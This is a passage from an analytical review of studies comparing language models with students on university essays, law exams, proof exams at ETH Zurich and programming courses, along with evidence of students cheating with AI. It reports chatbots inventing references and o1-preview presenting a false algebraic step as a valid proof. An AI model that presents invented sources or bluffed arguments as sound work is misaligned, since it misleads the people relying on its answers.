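The models in both British experiments are now old. Hunt and Di Miceli (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of 3 Large Language Models in Higher Education*, gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot essay tasks in computer science education and biomedical science in April 2024 and again in February 2026. Each prompt set a word count and a minimum number of citations. Two scorers marked every essay out of 100 without seeing each other's marks. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two scorers agree perfectly,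 was 0.76 in both years.

Across all the essays, marks did not change significantly between the two years. They rose in computing and stayed level in biomedical science. A change as large as the one in computing would arise by chance about one time in ten thousand, but the reported statistics imply only 24 marks for 12 essays, two essays per chatbot in each year. Two marks for the same essay are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The study included no student essays, so the scorers knew they were marking chatbots, and the marks cannot show where the chatbots would rank in a class of students.

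Markers complained less in 2026 about a lack of critical analysis, but the chatbots still invented sources:

| Field | Year | References | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2024 | 27 | 10 (37%) |
| Computing | 2026 | 33 | 5 (15%) |
| Biomedical science | 2024 | 53 | 25 (47%) |
| Biomedical science | 2026 | 70 | 25 (36%) |

Gemini produced 22 of the 25 invented biomedical references in 2024 and 13 of the 25 in 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot together got worse in that field, inventing 3 of 28 references in 2024 and 12 of 50 in 2026. Some of the genuine references also did not support the sentence that cited them.

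Shardlow and Latham predicted in 2023 that obviously fake references would disappear once developers connected chatbots to online sources. Nearly three in ten of the 2026 references were probably still invented, at least with free chatbots. A reference list is therefore more useful to a marker than a feeling about style, because anyone can check whether a source exists. A lecturer can also deduct marks for an invented source without proving who invented it. But a careful student can check the list before handing the essay in, so checking references mainly catches careless cheating.

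The chatbots also had trouble with length. In 2024, ChatGPT and Copilot wrote close to the requested number of words on average, but by 2026 they wrote only about three quarters of that number. Gemini improved from 75% to 93%. Hunt and Di Miceli conclude that free chatbots struggle beyond 500 words. But a long word limit is weak protection against cheating, since a student can ask the chatbot to continue, as the Reading researchers did.

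### Law exams graded on the students' curve

In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave their own final exams to a stronger model, o3, with its reasoning effort set to high (Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues, 2025, *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*). They graded its answers on the same curve as the students', so each grade depended on how the script compared with the class. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) lists three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

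When the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it did not noticeably outperform o3, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* Blair-Stanek, Tobin and colleagues (2026) ask in their title whether performance is plateauing.

Grades can plateau while the model keeps improving. No script can score above an A+, and o3 already had three of them, so GPT-5.5 could improve on only five of the eight grades if the exams were comparable. Because the exams are graded on a curve, a better model could also earn the same grade as its predecessor if students learned more in 2026, perhaps with help from AI. Each exam yields a single letter grade, and markers of long legal answers can disagree widely, as the Thai examiners did over one essay, so eight grades could easily fail to show a small improvement.

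The professors found clear, fixable explanations for two of o3's lowest grades in 2025. If the same faults persisted, the second result may reflect those faults more than legal reasoning in general. The professors also ran the experiment and graded the answers themselves, so unless they disguised the scripts, their expectations could have affected the grades in either year.

For a law teacher, how well chatbots do now matters more than the trend, because a take-home exam that a chatbot passes with at least a B is already insecure and would stay so even if models never improved.

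## Proof-based algorithms exams at ETH Zurich

An essay can earn a fair grade for being fluent and well informed, but one invalid step can make a proof fail. Ding and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, on proofs that computer science students at ETH Zurich had to write. As at the Open University, the markers did not know that any of the scripts came from a model.

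### Two exams of four exercises

The third-year course covers the theory of algorithms. It is a core course of the theoretical computer science major, so its students are probably better at proofs than those in a typical class. Its two take-home exams have four exercises each. Students must design algorithms and prove that they are correct and fast enough. They get two weeks and may use the course materials and the internet. Before each exam, the teaching team solves the exercises and checks that no ready-made solutions are online.

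A member of the team who did no marking entered the exercises into both models. The prompts contained little besides the exercise, and included lecture material only where an exercise relied on a particular theorem. Each model answered every exercise three times, and the researchers submitted the best answer alongside 134 student scripts in the first exam and 122 in the second. The markers were doctoral students and former top students of the course, and doctoral-level markers reviewed the first round of grades. The markers learned of the experiment only after they had finished, and all agreed to the use of the results.

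| Exam | Pass mark | GPT-4o | Students GPT-4o outscored | o1-preview | Students o1-preview outscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 46% | 18% | 62% | 36% |
| Second | 60% | 56% | 6% | 92% | 58% |

GPT-4o failed both exams by four points. It outscored 18% of the students on the first exam, so at least that many students failed too. o1-preview passed both, but its 92% on the second exam was only a little above the middle of the class. That exam was easier than the first, and more than three quarters of the students got full marks on one of its exercises.

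Ding and colleagues conclude that o1-preview could pass the course. Their results cover only the take-home exams, not the written exams that students sit in person.

### Three kinds of error

The researchers sorted the markers' comments into three types:

- Unjustified claims sound plausible but lack a sufficient argument.
- Misleading claims are wrong arguments that the answer presents as valid.
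- Mathematical errors include slips in algebra, misused theorems and forgotten special cases.

| Type of error | Exercises where GPT-4o made it | Exercises where o1-preview made it |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified claims | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Misleading claims | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Mathematical errors | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

o1-preview wrote longer answers and spelled out more of the steps, which probably explains much of the difference in unjustified claims. These claims did not always cost marks, because the marking scheme did not always penalise them. A script could therefore score well with gaps in its proofs, whether a student or a model wrote it.

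The markers found misleading claims the hardest to deal with. They had to work out why a confident argument failed, which takes longer than checking a correct one. An exercise on counting trees, which are networks without loops, shows how such a claim can slip through. It asks for a proof that there are k·n^(n−k−1) ways to connect n labelled points into k trees, if k chosen points must each lie in a different tree. o1-preview set up a suitable calculation, which came down to one fraction:

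((k − 1)n + n − k) / (n − 1)

The top of this fraction equals k(n − 1), so the fraction equals k and the proof is complete. o1-preview instead simplified the top to n(k − 1). It then said that n/(n − 1) approaches 1 and declared the formula proved, although this would give k − 1, not k. For a single tree, where k = 1, its expression equals zero, which would mean the points cannot be connected. The markers' published comments on this part mention a missing base case and a misnamed function but not the false step. The study did not count that step as a misleading claim, so its count for o1-preview is probably too low.

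The exercise gave o1-preview the formula to prove, but in another exercise the models had to find the formula themselves. The numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ⁿ are inserted in random order into a binary search tree. The first number goes at the top, and each later number moves down from there, going left at numbers larger than itself and right at smaller ones. The task is to find the average sum of the numbers on the path from the top to the largest number.

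With only the numbers 2 and 4, the path is 2 and 4 if 2 goes in first, and just 4 if 4 goes in first, so the average sum is (6 + 4)/2 = 5. Both models arrived at the same final formula, which gives 4 instead of 5. They had treated the numbers to the right of the top one as a new sequence starting at 2, though those numbers are larger. Ding and colleagues write that o1-preview reached the correct solution here, but their markers noted the missing factor in their comments.

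### A satisfiability problem disguised as a circuit

Lecturers often reword a known problem so that students can't find its solution online. One exercise on the second exam is a reworded version of the satisfiability problem, in which one picks true or false for each variable to satisfy as many conditions like "A or not B or C" as possible. The variables become wires carrying 0 or 1, and the conditions become gates that switch on if at least one of their inputs is 1. Some inputs are negated, which swaps 0 and 1. Each gate that is on adds a fixed current to the output.

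One part asks for a fast method that always achieves at least half of the maximum output. o1-preview's answer runs as follows:

1. Set every wire to 0 and add up the output. Then set every wire to 1 and do the same.
2. A gate that is off in the first setting has no negated inputs, so it is on in the second. Every gate is therefore on in at least one of the two.
3. The two outputs together equal at least the current of all the gates, which is at least the maximum output. The larger of the two is therefore at least half the maximum.

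GPT-4o also compared a setting with its opposite, but it asserted without proof that one of them must reach half. The marker replied that GPT-4o was assuming what it had to show.

o1-preview's answer is better than the lecturers' own published solution, which picks the setting that switches on more gates. That fails when the currents differ. Suppose two gates with a current of 1 are on only in the first setting, and a gate with a current of 100 is on only in the second. The lecturers' method picks the first setting and gets 2, although choosing each wire separately could give 102. o1-preview compared the currents and would have picked the second.

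In the last part, students had to prove that a more elaborate method reaches about 63% of the maximum on average. The exam suggested two inequalities. o1-preview replaced the first with a shorter valid argument, while GPT-4o went straight from a hint to the conclusion. So o1-preview did not reproduce the lecturers' proof, though it may have reproduced another one.

### Point location, where both models went wrong

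An exercise on the first exam starts with n points in the plane and a fixed distance d. For any new location q, the program must list all points within distance d of q. The number of steps may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of n plus the number of points listed.

The solution draws a circle of radius d around every point in advance. The circles cut the plane into regions, and every location in a region has the same list of nearby points. Vertical lines through the circles' crossings and their left and right edges divide the plane into strips. The program finds the right strip by repeated halving, then the right region within it, and reads off the list.

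Both models used a k-d tree instead, which repeatedly splits the points in half, alternately by horizontal and vertical position. In both answers, the search follows both halves whenever q is within d of a dividing line. The models' argument that the search takes few steps relies on the tree having few levels, but few levels mean few steps only if the search rarely follows both halves. If all n points lie on a ring just outside distance d from q, the search finds nothing yet visits nearly every point.

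The students did much better than both models on this exercise. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models lacked familiarity with the course or were weak at geometry. The first explanation is plausible because the lectures covered point location and the models did not have the notes. Repeating the exercise with the notes would distinguish between the two explanations. Lecturers who want to use geometry questions as protection against language models should also try them on a current model, since o1-preview is older than o3, which beat every student in the thermodynamics exam at Kaiserslautern.

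### Are the scores a lower bound?

Ding and colleagues describe their scores as a realistic lower bound on what the models can do for a student. They used plain prompts and gave the models almost no course material, so a student who wrote better prompts might get higher scores.

Other choices helped the models, especially keeping the best of three answers. If the marks for an exercise vary between attempts along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three attempts will score about 8.5 points more, on average, than a single one. o1-preview passed the first exam by 12 points, so selection alone could account for its pass only if the standard deviation were about 14 points or more. Selection is much less likely to explain its 32-point margin on the second exam.

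The researchers also removed repeated questions, unnecessary headings, most bullet points and visible preliminary thinking, but did not change the arguments. Only the marker of one exercise became suspicious. The other markers could not distinguish the models' scripts from the students' even after learning which were which. Unedited answers would be more likely to be detected.

The scores therefore more likely overestimate what a weak student would get by handing in the first answer. They are a lower bound only for a student who can prompt well and judge the result. The finding that GPT-4o failed is more certain, because it failed even with its best answers.

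### An exercise without a known solution

o1-preview did best on problems with well-documented solutions, so Ding and colleagues suspected that it partly relied on similar solutions it had seen in training. To test this, they used an exercise from the previous year's exam. It came from a book that had stated the problem incorrectly and gave no solution, and the researchers found none online.

In the exercise, a coin flip decides the direction of each link in a network. The directions define a table of 1s, −1s and 0s, from which a single number, the determinant, is calculated. On average, the determinant equals the number of ways to pair up all the points so that a link joins each pair. The markers had no complaints about o1-preview's proof of this.

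The next part concerns the average of the squared determinant. Laying one pairing over another produces loops, and students must prove that each loop contributes a factor of 3. In the lecturers' proof, each loop allows six combinations, split equally between two pairs of pairings, which gives three for each. o1-preview and GPT-4o both gave wrong reasons for the factor. o1-preview counted two contributions and added "one subtle additional contribution" to reach 3.

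This failure fits the suspicion that o1-preview depends on remembered solutions, but the exercise may simply have been hard. Ding and colleagues report no student marks for it. o1-preview also forced its argument to the stated result in the tree-counting exercise, which leads to Cayley's formula, a famous result with many published proofs. Since it bluffed even on a well-known result, this failure does not have to come from an unfamiliar one.

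The circuit exercise doesn't settle the matter either. o1-preview may have recognised the satisfiability problem behind the new wording, but lecturers also want students to recognise familiar structures in unfamiliar settings. A better test would use several new problems and several familiar ones, chosen so that students score equally well on both sets. If o1-preview did much worse on the new ones, that would be good evidence of recall.

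### When students use a model too

The students in Zurich had two weeks and internet access, so some of them may have used AI, possibly the same model that the study tested. The class would then include both students who worked alone and students who worked with a model.

The effect on a comparison is easiest to see if some students simply hand in the model's answers. Let m be the model's mark, h the average of the students who work alone, and u the share who copy. The class average is (1 − u)h + um, so

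model's lead over the class = (1 − u)(m − h)

If the model scores 80, 40% of the class copies its answers and the rest average 60, the model's lead over the class average shrinks from 20 points to 12. The distortion is larger if the weakest students copy, because the class would then have averaged less than 60 without AI.

Copying pulls the model's percentile rank towards the middle. If a share u of students copy the model's answers, about half of their scripts score lower than its own, and the model beats a share p of those who work alone, then its rank is (1 − u)p + u/2. With 40% copying, a rank of 90 falls to 74, but a rank of 20 rises to 32. If the students who copy also improve on the model's answers, they all rank above it, and a rank of 90 falls to 54.

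Ding and colleagues argue that AI use among the students would make o1-preview's results more impressive. This is right if those students did better than o1-preview. On the second exam, o1-preview ranked at the 58th percentile. If a third of the class had started from its answers and improved them, it would have ranked at the 87th percentile among the rest. But on the first exam, where it ranked at the 36th percentile, students who copied its answers outright would have raised its rank. If a fifth of the class had done so, it would have beaten only about 33% of the others. Nobody knows how many students used AI, so these figures are only illustrations. The point location exercise is better evidence of what students could do themselves, because neither of the two models would have given them the right approach.

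### A midterm and a final at Brown

A course at Brown University in the United States shows how much unsupervised marks can differ from supervised ones. Topaz and Bahl (2026) analysed its published marks in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*. In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave his welfare economics class a take-home midterm for the first time. Students had eleven hours to complete a two-hour exam and were on their honour not to consult anything. Enrolment reached 86 after he announced the format, compared with the usual 30 or so.

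The class averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm, while earlier midterms, which Serrano calls easier, had averaged 65 to 80. Many students proved one result with the same roundabout argument instead of the standard short, direct proof, and ChatGPT produced the same argument when Serrano gave it the question. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, after averaging 95.7 on the midterm. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI.

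The fall in the average does not prove this, because the final may have been harder, and students had less time and more stress. But these factors would lower everyone's mark by a similar amount, so the best students on the midterm should still tend to do best on the final. The correlation between the two marks was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Topaz and Bahl simulated 2,000 classes with generous allowances of 20 points for the take-home format, 12 for a harder final and 6 for anxiety. The correlation averaged 0.59 and was never as low as 0.06. They also cite a pre-ChatGPT study of 18 courses in which students' unsupervised and supervised marks correlated at 0.59. A weak correlation could still exist at Brown, because 59 students are too few to detect one reliably.

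The link could have broken because students used answers from ChatGPT, copied from one another, or took a final that tested largely different skills, and the marks are not enough to tell which. Topaz and Bahl therefore give no estimate of how many students cheated, and they warn against using the marks to accuse anyone. The matching proofs are more direct evidence of AI use than the marks.

Whatever the cause, a model that scored 80 on both exams would be 16 points below these students on the midterm and 31 above them on the final. Supervision also changed who was in the class, since about 22 of the 27 students who left had perfect midterm marks.

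### Half a million grades in Texas

The Brown case is one class that made the news. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) covers ordinary courses, using 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas in the autumn terms of 2018 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees* (2026) gives the sample as more than 500,000 students, but students who took several courses are counted more than once.

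Chirikov measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that involved writing or coding, according to syllabuses published before ChatGPT came out. He then compared how grades changed in more and less exposed courses, which removes any trend that affected all courses equally. After 2022, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of such tasks than in a course with none. These tasks made up 24% of the average course, so the estimate implies a rise of about 3 points for that course. The exposure measure does not show how many students in a course used AI.

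The rise depended on how much homework counted toward the grade. In courses where it counted for no more than 30%, the estimated rise was under 2 points and could be chance. In the other courses, the estimate was 16 points higher. If AI had helped students learn more, or stronger students had moved into the exposed courses, grades should have risen in both groups. Chirikov concludes that AI was doing students' work for them. This is the most likely explanation, though courses with a lot of homework may differ in other ways.

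As a check, Chirikov repeated the analysis with oral presentations, which AI does less well, and found no significant effect. But the estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding. The evidence on computing is also weak, because only about 21 of the courses set any coding tasks, and the estimate for coding alone was 3 points with a standard error of 13.

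The results suggest that AI has raised the marks of many student comparison groups a little and of a few a lot, mostly where students work unsupervised. A lecturer can avoid inflated student marks by using scripts from before 2022, as the Open University did, or by comparing the model with students in a supervised exam. Ding and colleagues recommend gradually reducing the weight of take-home exams and adding assessments in class. According to Topaz and Bahl, Princeton University scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 in spring 2026.

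Chirikov told Times Higher Education that tasks such as writing a research paper or building an app need sustained work, and that a general return to exams would narrow what universities teach. A two-week proof exercise also needs sustained work, which a supervised exam can't fully test. Ding and colleagues suggest deducting more marks for unjustified and misleading claims to help separate human reasoning from a model's. But they counted these errors only in the models' scripts, so their results don't show whether students make them less often.

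The Zurich students also sit written exams in person, so the lecturers could check the comparison group by comparing each student's supervised and take-home marks, as Topaz and Bahl did for Brown. A strong correlation would suggest that the take-home marks still reflect what the students can do.

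## Programming tests and coding assignments

A computer can run a program and check much of it automatically, so teachers can mark a language model's code in almost the same way as a student's. Studies comparing the two still have conflicting results. In a Java course in Estonia, most of the chatbots tested in 2026 beat the average student. In a 2024 study of a Python course for physicists in England, the students beat both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The English study used older models, but the two courses also gave marks for different things.

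### Five chatbots in a Java course

*Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) tested five chatbots on a first-year course at the University of Tartu. In object-oriented programming, a program consists of objects that represent things such as a laptop or the person who rents it, each with its own data and actions. The researchers chose the chatbots that students named most often in a survey, using the free versions of ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the university provides to students.

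Two programming tests and an exam make up almost 64% of the course mark. In each test, students have 105 minutes to write a complete Java program, which they can run and correct as they go. A program that does not compile, and so cannot run, gets zero. In the 60-minute exam, students answer 13 short questions and one long one, mostly about pieces of code, and may not run any code.

The researchers pasted three versions of each test and ten exam questions per topic into each chatbot in the original Estonian, without added instructions, and kept the first answer. The course instructor marked the answers with the usual scheme, and the paper describes no attempt to hide that they came from chatbots. The comparison group is 285 students from an earlier year. The same student averages appear in Lepp and Kaimre's *How Proficient Is Generative AI in an Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Course?*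 (2025), in which ChatGPT-3.5 and Copilot took the same tests.

| | Test 1 (out of 16) | Test 2 (out of 16) | Exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, 2025 study | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| Copilot, 2025 study | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
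| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| Students' average | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
| Students' median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |

Every chatbot beat the average student on the three marks added together, where the students averaged 54.9 out of 65 and the lowest chatbot, Copilot, got 56.2. The abstract says that every chatbot scored higher than the average student, but this is not true of each test. Copilot fell below the student average on test 1 and Claude on test 2, each because one of its three programs did not compile. Copilot's program had three single quotation marks in a row, and Claude's lacked a line that tells Java where to find ready-made code. With these errors fixed, the programs would have earned 15 and 16 points respectively.

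Two of the 30 programs failed to compile and scored zero. A student who copied either one would have seen the error message and could probably have fixed it, so the zeros understate what a cheating student could get. Two failures are also too few to measure how often chatbots make such mistakes, since they are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 21%.

The rule also lowers the students' average. If ten of the 285 students had handed in programs that did not compile, the other 275 would have averaged 15.1 on test 1 instead of 14.6. Those ten scores would hardly affect the median, and the chatbots do less well against it. ChatGPT-5.2 beat the students' average on test 1 by 1.14 points but their median by only 0.05. In the earlier study, ChatGPT-3.5 scored 15.25 on one version of this test. That was above the students' average of 14.95 but below their lower quartile, so about three quarters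 of the class did better.

On the exam, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude scored above the students' upper quartile, DeepSeek and Copilot scored close to it, and none reached the top tenth. The exam begins with a declaration of honesty worth one point. The chatbots' published totals match the sum of their marks on the separate questions only if they include that point, so their real leads over the students are one point smaller.

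### What changed in a year

ChatGPT's exam score rose by 7.2 points, which moved it from the bottom quarter of the class to the top quarter. The gain reflects more than one year of progress, because GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the first study appeared. About 1.4 points of the gain come from questions with pictures, which earned nothing the first time because the researchers could not enter them. Most of the rest comes from better answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's average rose from 1 to 2 out of 2 on strings, files and lists, and by the same amount on data structures. On the long question it rose from 4.3 to 5.7 out of 6. Copilot had less room to improve and gained 2.4 points, 1.0 of them on questions with pictures.

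Reusing the questions makes the two years comparable but risks contamination, since the researchers had published a few of the questions and typed all the text questions into two chatbots. Contamination probably explains little of the improvement, because DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude were not part of the first study and did about as well as the two chatbots that were.

### Errors that recur

Most of the remaining errors concern interfaces and abstract classes. In Java, an interface lists actions for a class to provide. An abstract class is a partly finished class that other classes complete, so it can leave some of these actions to them. DeepSeek, Copilot and Claude wrongly answered that an abstract class must provide them all. All five chatbots wrongly answered that an interface cannot contain constants.

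All five chatbots also wrongly assumed that Java's readInt command could not be used to read data written with writeUTF. The writeUTF command stores text as a two-byte length followed by the letters, and readInt reads any four bytes as a whole number. If a program writes "ab" with writeUTF and reads it back with readInt, it gets the number 156,002, which is useless, but no error occurs.

Other errors came from reading the task too loosely:

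- ChatGPT and DeepSeek never specified the required file encoding on test 1.
- ChatGPT made methods public that should have been private on every version of test 2, as it had the year before. The Estonian text expresses this requirement indirectly, by stating that nobody should be able to use the methods from outside the class.
- When a question asked for every valid answer, the chatbots often gave only one.

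The picture questions show the window that a program draws. ChatGPT averaged 1.4 out of 2 on them, Claude 1.2, Copilot 1.0 and Gemini 0.8. One chatbot described a black square below a red circle when the square was above the circle.

Lepp and Kaimre conclude that the chatbots are worse at concepts than at writing whole programs, because they did better on the tests than on the exam. But the students' average also fell, from 91% on test 1 and 84% on test 2 to 82% on the exam, so the exam may just be harder. The researchers note that the chatbots' errors resemble well-known misconceptions among beginners. The study gives only total marks for students, so it doesn't show whether they did any better than the chatbots on interfaces.

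### Fourteen plots at Durham

Students scored higher than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Yeadon, Peach and Testrow's *A comparison of human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 performance* (2024), a study of a ten-week Python course for physics and natural sciences students at Durham University. The course's eight assignments include 14 plots, such as the paths of a cannonball fired at different angles. Three markers with doctorates in physics scored each plot out of five, without knowing who or what had produced it. They marked 50 submissions by students from 2023/24 and 50 that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had produced in whole or in part, ten for each condition.

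The markers then judged whether AI or a human had written each submission, using a four-point scale that the researchers converted to numbers: definitely AI (0), probably AI (1), probably human (2) and definitely human (3).

| Author | Average mark | Average authorship rating |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 91.1% | 2.37 |
| GPT-4, improved prompt | 81.1% | 1.17 |
| Half students, half GPT-4 with improved prompt | 76.0% | 1.30 |
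| GPT-4, plain prompt | 71.9% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5, improved prompt | 48.8% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 30.9% | 0.03 |

The improved prompts left out irrelevant text, defined terms more clearly and explained the aim of each plot. They raised GPT-4's score by 9 points and GPT-3.5's by 18. Writing such prompts would require a student to do some of the thinking for the assignment.

Even the plain prompts gave the models a lot of help. Automatic tests decide 30% to 60% of the marks in each assignment, and the researchers filled in the correct code for that part before the models began. They also discarded failed runs and blank figures, although a student would lose marks for a blank figure, and reran the models until they had ten submissions of each kind. The students scored higher on the plots despite this help, so their lead there is secure. The study cannot show who would have scored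 higher on whole assignments, because GPT-4 never attempted the automatically tested part.

Students may have had an advantage over GPT-4 on one plot. The task compares three methods of finding where x − tanh(2x) equals zero. The expected answer is near 0.96, but the function is also zero at x = 0. Newton-Raphson, one of the methods, reaches 0.958 in one step if it starts at 1, but converges to 0 if it starts at 0.1. The students had probably seen a graph of the function in their notebooks, while GPT-4 had only the formula. GPT-4 averaged 1.5 out of 5 with the plain prompt and 4.1 with the improved one.

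The mixed submissions, half student work and half GPT-4 work, averaged 76%, but they should have averaged about 86%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the five students whose plots they used were relatively weak. Those students would have needed to average about 71%, but the small standard error of the class average implies that individual marks typically vary by only about 5 points. Five students drawn at random would be very unlikely to average that low, so something else may have lowered these marks.

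### How the markers recognised GPT-4

When the researchers reduced the four ratings to "AI" or "human", the markers were right 85.3% of the time (89%, 77% and 90% individually), against 50% for guessing. Students had written 92.1% of the submissions rated "definitely human", but also 8.4% of those rated "definitely AI". The models' plots had misaligned elements, odd font sizes and default colours, while some students chose unusual, even garish, colour schemes. Plots were much easier to recognise as AI work than the psychology answers at Reading, though the markers there were not asked to rate authorship.

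This success weakens the blinding, as correct guesses did in the Florida study. In an earlier version of the paper, Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024) report an intraclass correlation of 0.93 between the markers. Such close agreement rules out careless marking but not a shared bias against plots that look machine-made.

### What the marks reward

When grading rewards working code, it is hard for anyone to stand out. Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, studied one task in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students could submit their code to automatic tests as often as they liked. In nine of the ten semesters, nearly all students who tried the task got full marks, so even a perfect model could only tie with them. Scores were similarly high on the first Tartu test, where the median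 student got 98%, so the rule about programs that do not compile can decide whether a chatbot finishes above or below the class.

*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023) describes an early comparison in which researchers gave two Python exams to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They graded Codex with the same automatic tests and the same penalties for wrong submissions as the students. Codex scored about 78% on both exams and ranked 17th among 71 students.

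The marking at Durham emphasised clear, well-labelled figures and fast code. A student can look at a plot, notice that a label overlaps a line and move it, but GPT-4 wrote its code without seeing the plot. Current chatbots can often run code and inspect the image, so the students' advantage may be smaller now.

Models do worse on questions about concepts and under marking schemes that also assess code quality. Saborido-Fernández, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2024), in *ChatGPT as a Solver and Grader of Programming Exams written in Spanish*, gave GPT-3.5 a first-year exam that 90 students at Santiago de Compostela had sat in May 2023. It scored 65% with a plain prompt and 51.5% with a more elaborate one, compared with 57.6% for the students. The plain-prompt answers earned 89% of the marks on the three questions that mainly required code, but only 17% on a question about how an algorithm's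 running time grows and nothing on a formal specification of a data type. The same model could therefore score above or below the same class depending on the exam's balance of coding and theory.

Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, marked solutions for correctness, then algorithm design, then readability. A program that passes every test can still lose marks for using a forbidden function or an inefficient method. GPT-4o reached the top level on 69.8% of the homework problems. This is lower than the scores on common coding benchmarks, and the reasons the researchers give include the stricter marking, the multi-part tasks and the use of OCaml, a less widely used language. They did not compare the models with students.

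### Students from earlier years

Using the marks of an earlier class, as at Tartu, avoids having to recruit students and gives the model a test that students took for credit. The Tartu class probably doesn't predate ChatGPT, unlike the Open University's student scripts. The 2025 study lists a ban on chatbots among the test rules, so these students had probably learned Java with ChatGPT available. In *Does generative AI help in learning programming*, Lepp and Kaimre (2025) surveyed 231 students on the course and found that those who reported using chatbots more often tended to get lower marks.

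*Learning Behaviour and Assessment Dynamics*, a thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, compares 248 students who took an object-oriented programming course in 2022 with 230 who took it in 2025. The later group scored lower on the exam, but the exam had changed from unsupervised to supervised, which could explain the drop by itself, as at Brown.

Some courses have also changed their teaching in response to AI, although the effect on marks may be small. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) compares two ordinary semesters of an introductory course with a later one that allowed AI and asked students to explain their code in interviews. Average exam scores differed by less than 2.5% in every comparison, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

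Students' use of AI may leave their coursework marks unchanged while changing what those marks measure. At Carnegie Mellon, the cloud computing task kept the same specification from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, the average amount of code students changed between submissions almost tripled, which is consistent with students pasting in code from a chatbot, but scores stayed at the top of the scale. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) also found no significant change in assignment scores. The paper's explanation is that students could resubmit until their code passed, and had always been able to get help from teaching assistants, classmates or the web.

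AI use may have an effect on students that appears in exam marks but not in homework. *Argus* (2026) scores each student's homework for how much it looks AI-written. Students with the lowest scores, from 0 to 4, averaged 73.6% on exams, and those above 50 averaged 42.5%. If AI use causes the lower marks, a model would have a larger lead over a current class than over one from before students used AI. But weaker students may simply use AI more, in which case the class average need not have changed.

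Changes between years matter most for the Tartu results with narrow margins. A 2.5% shift in the class's marks would be less than one point on the exam, where ChatGPT-5.2 led the average student by 4.1 points. On the first programming test, the same shift would be about 0.4 points, eight times ChatGPT's lead over the median student.
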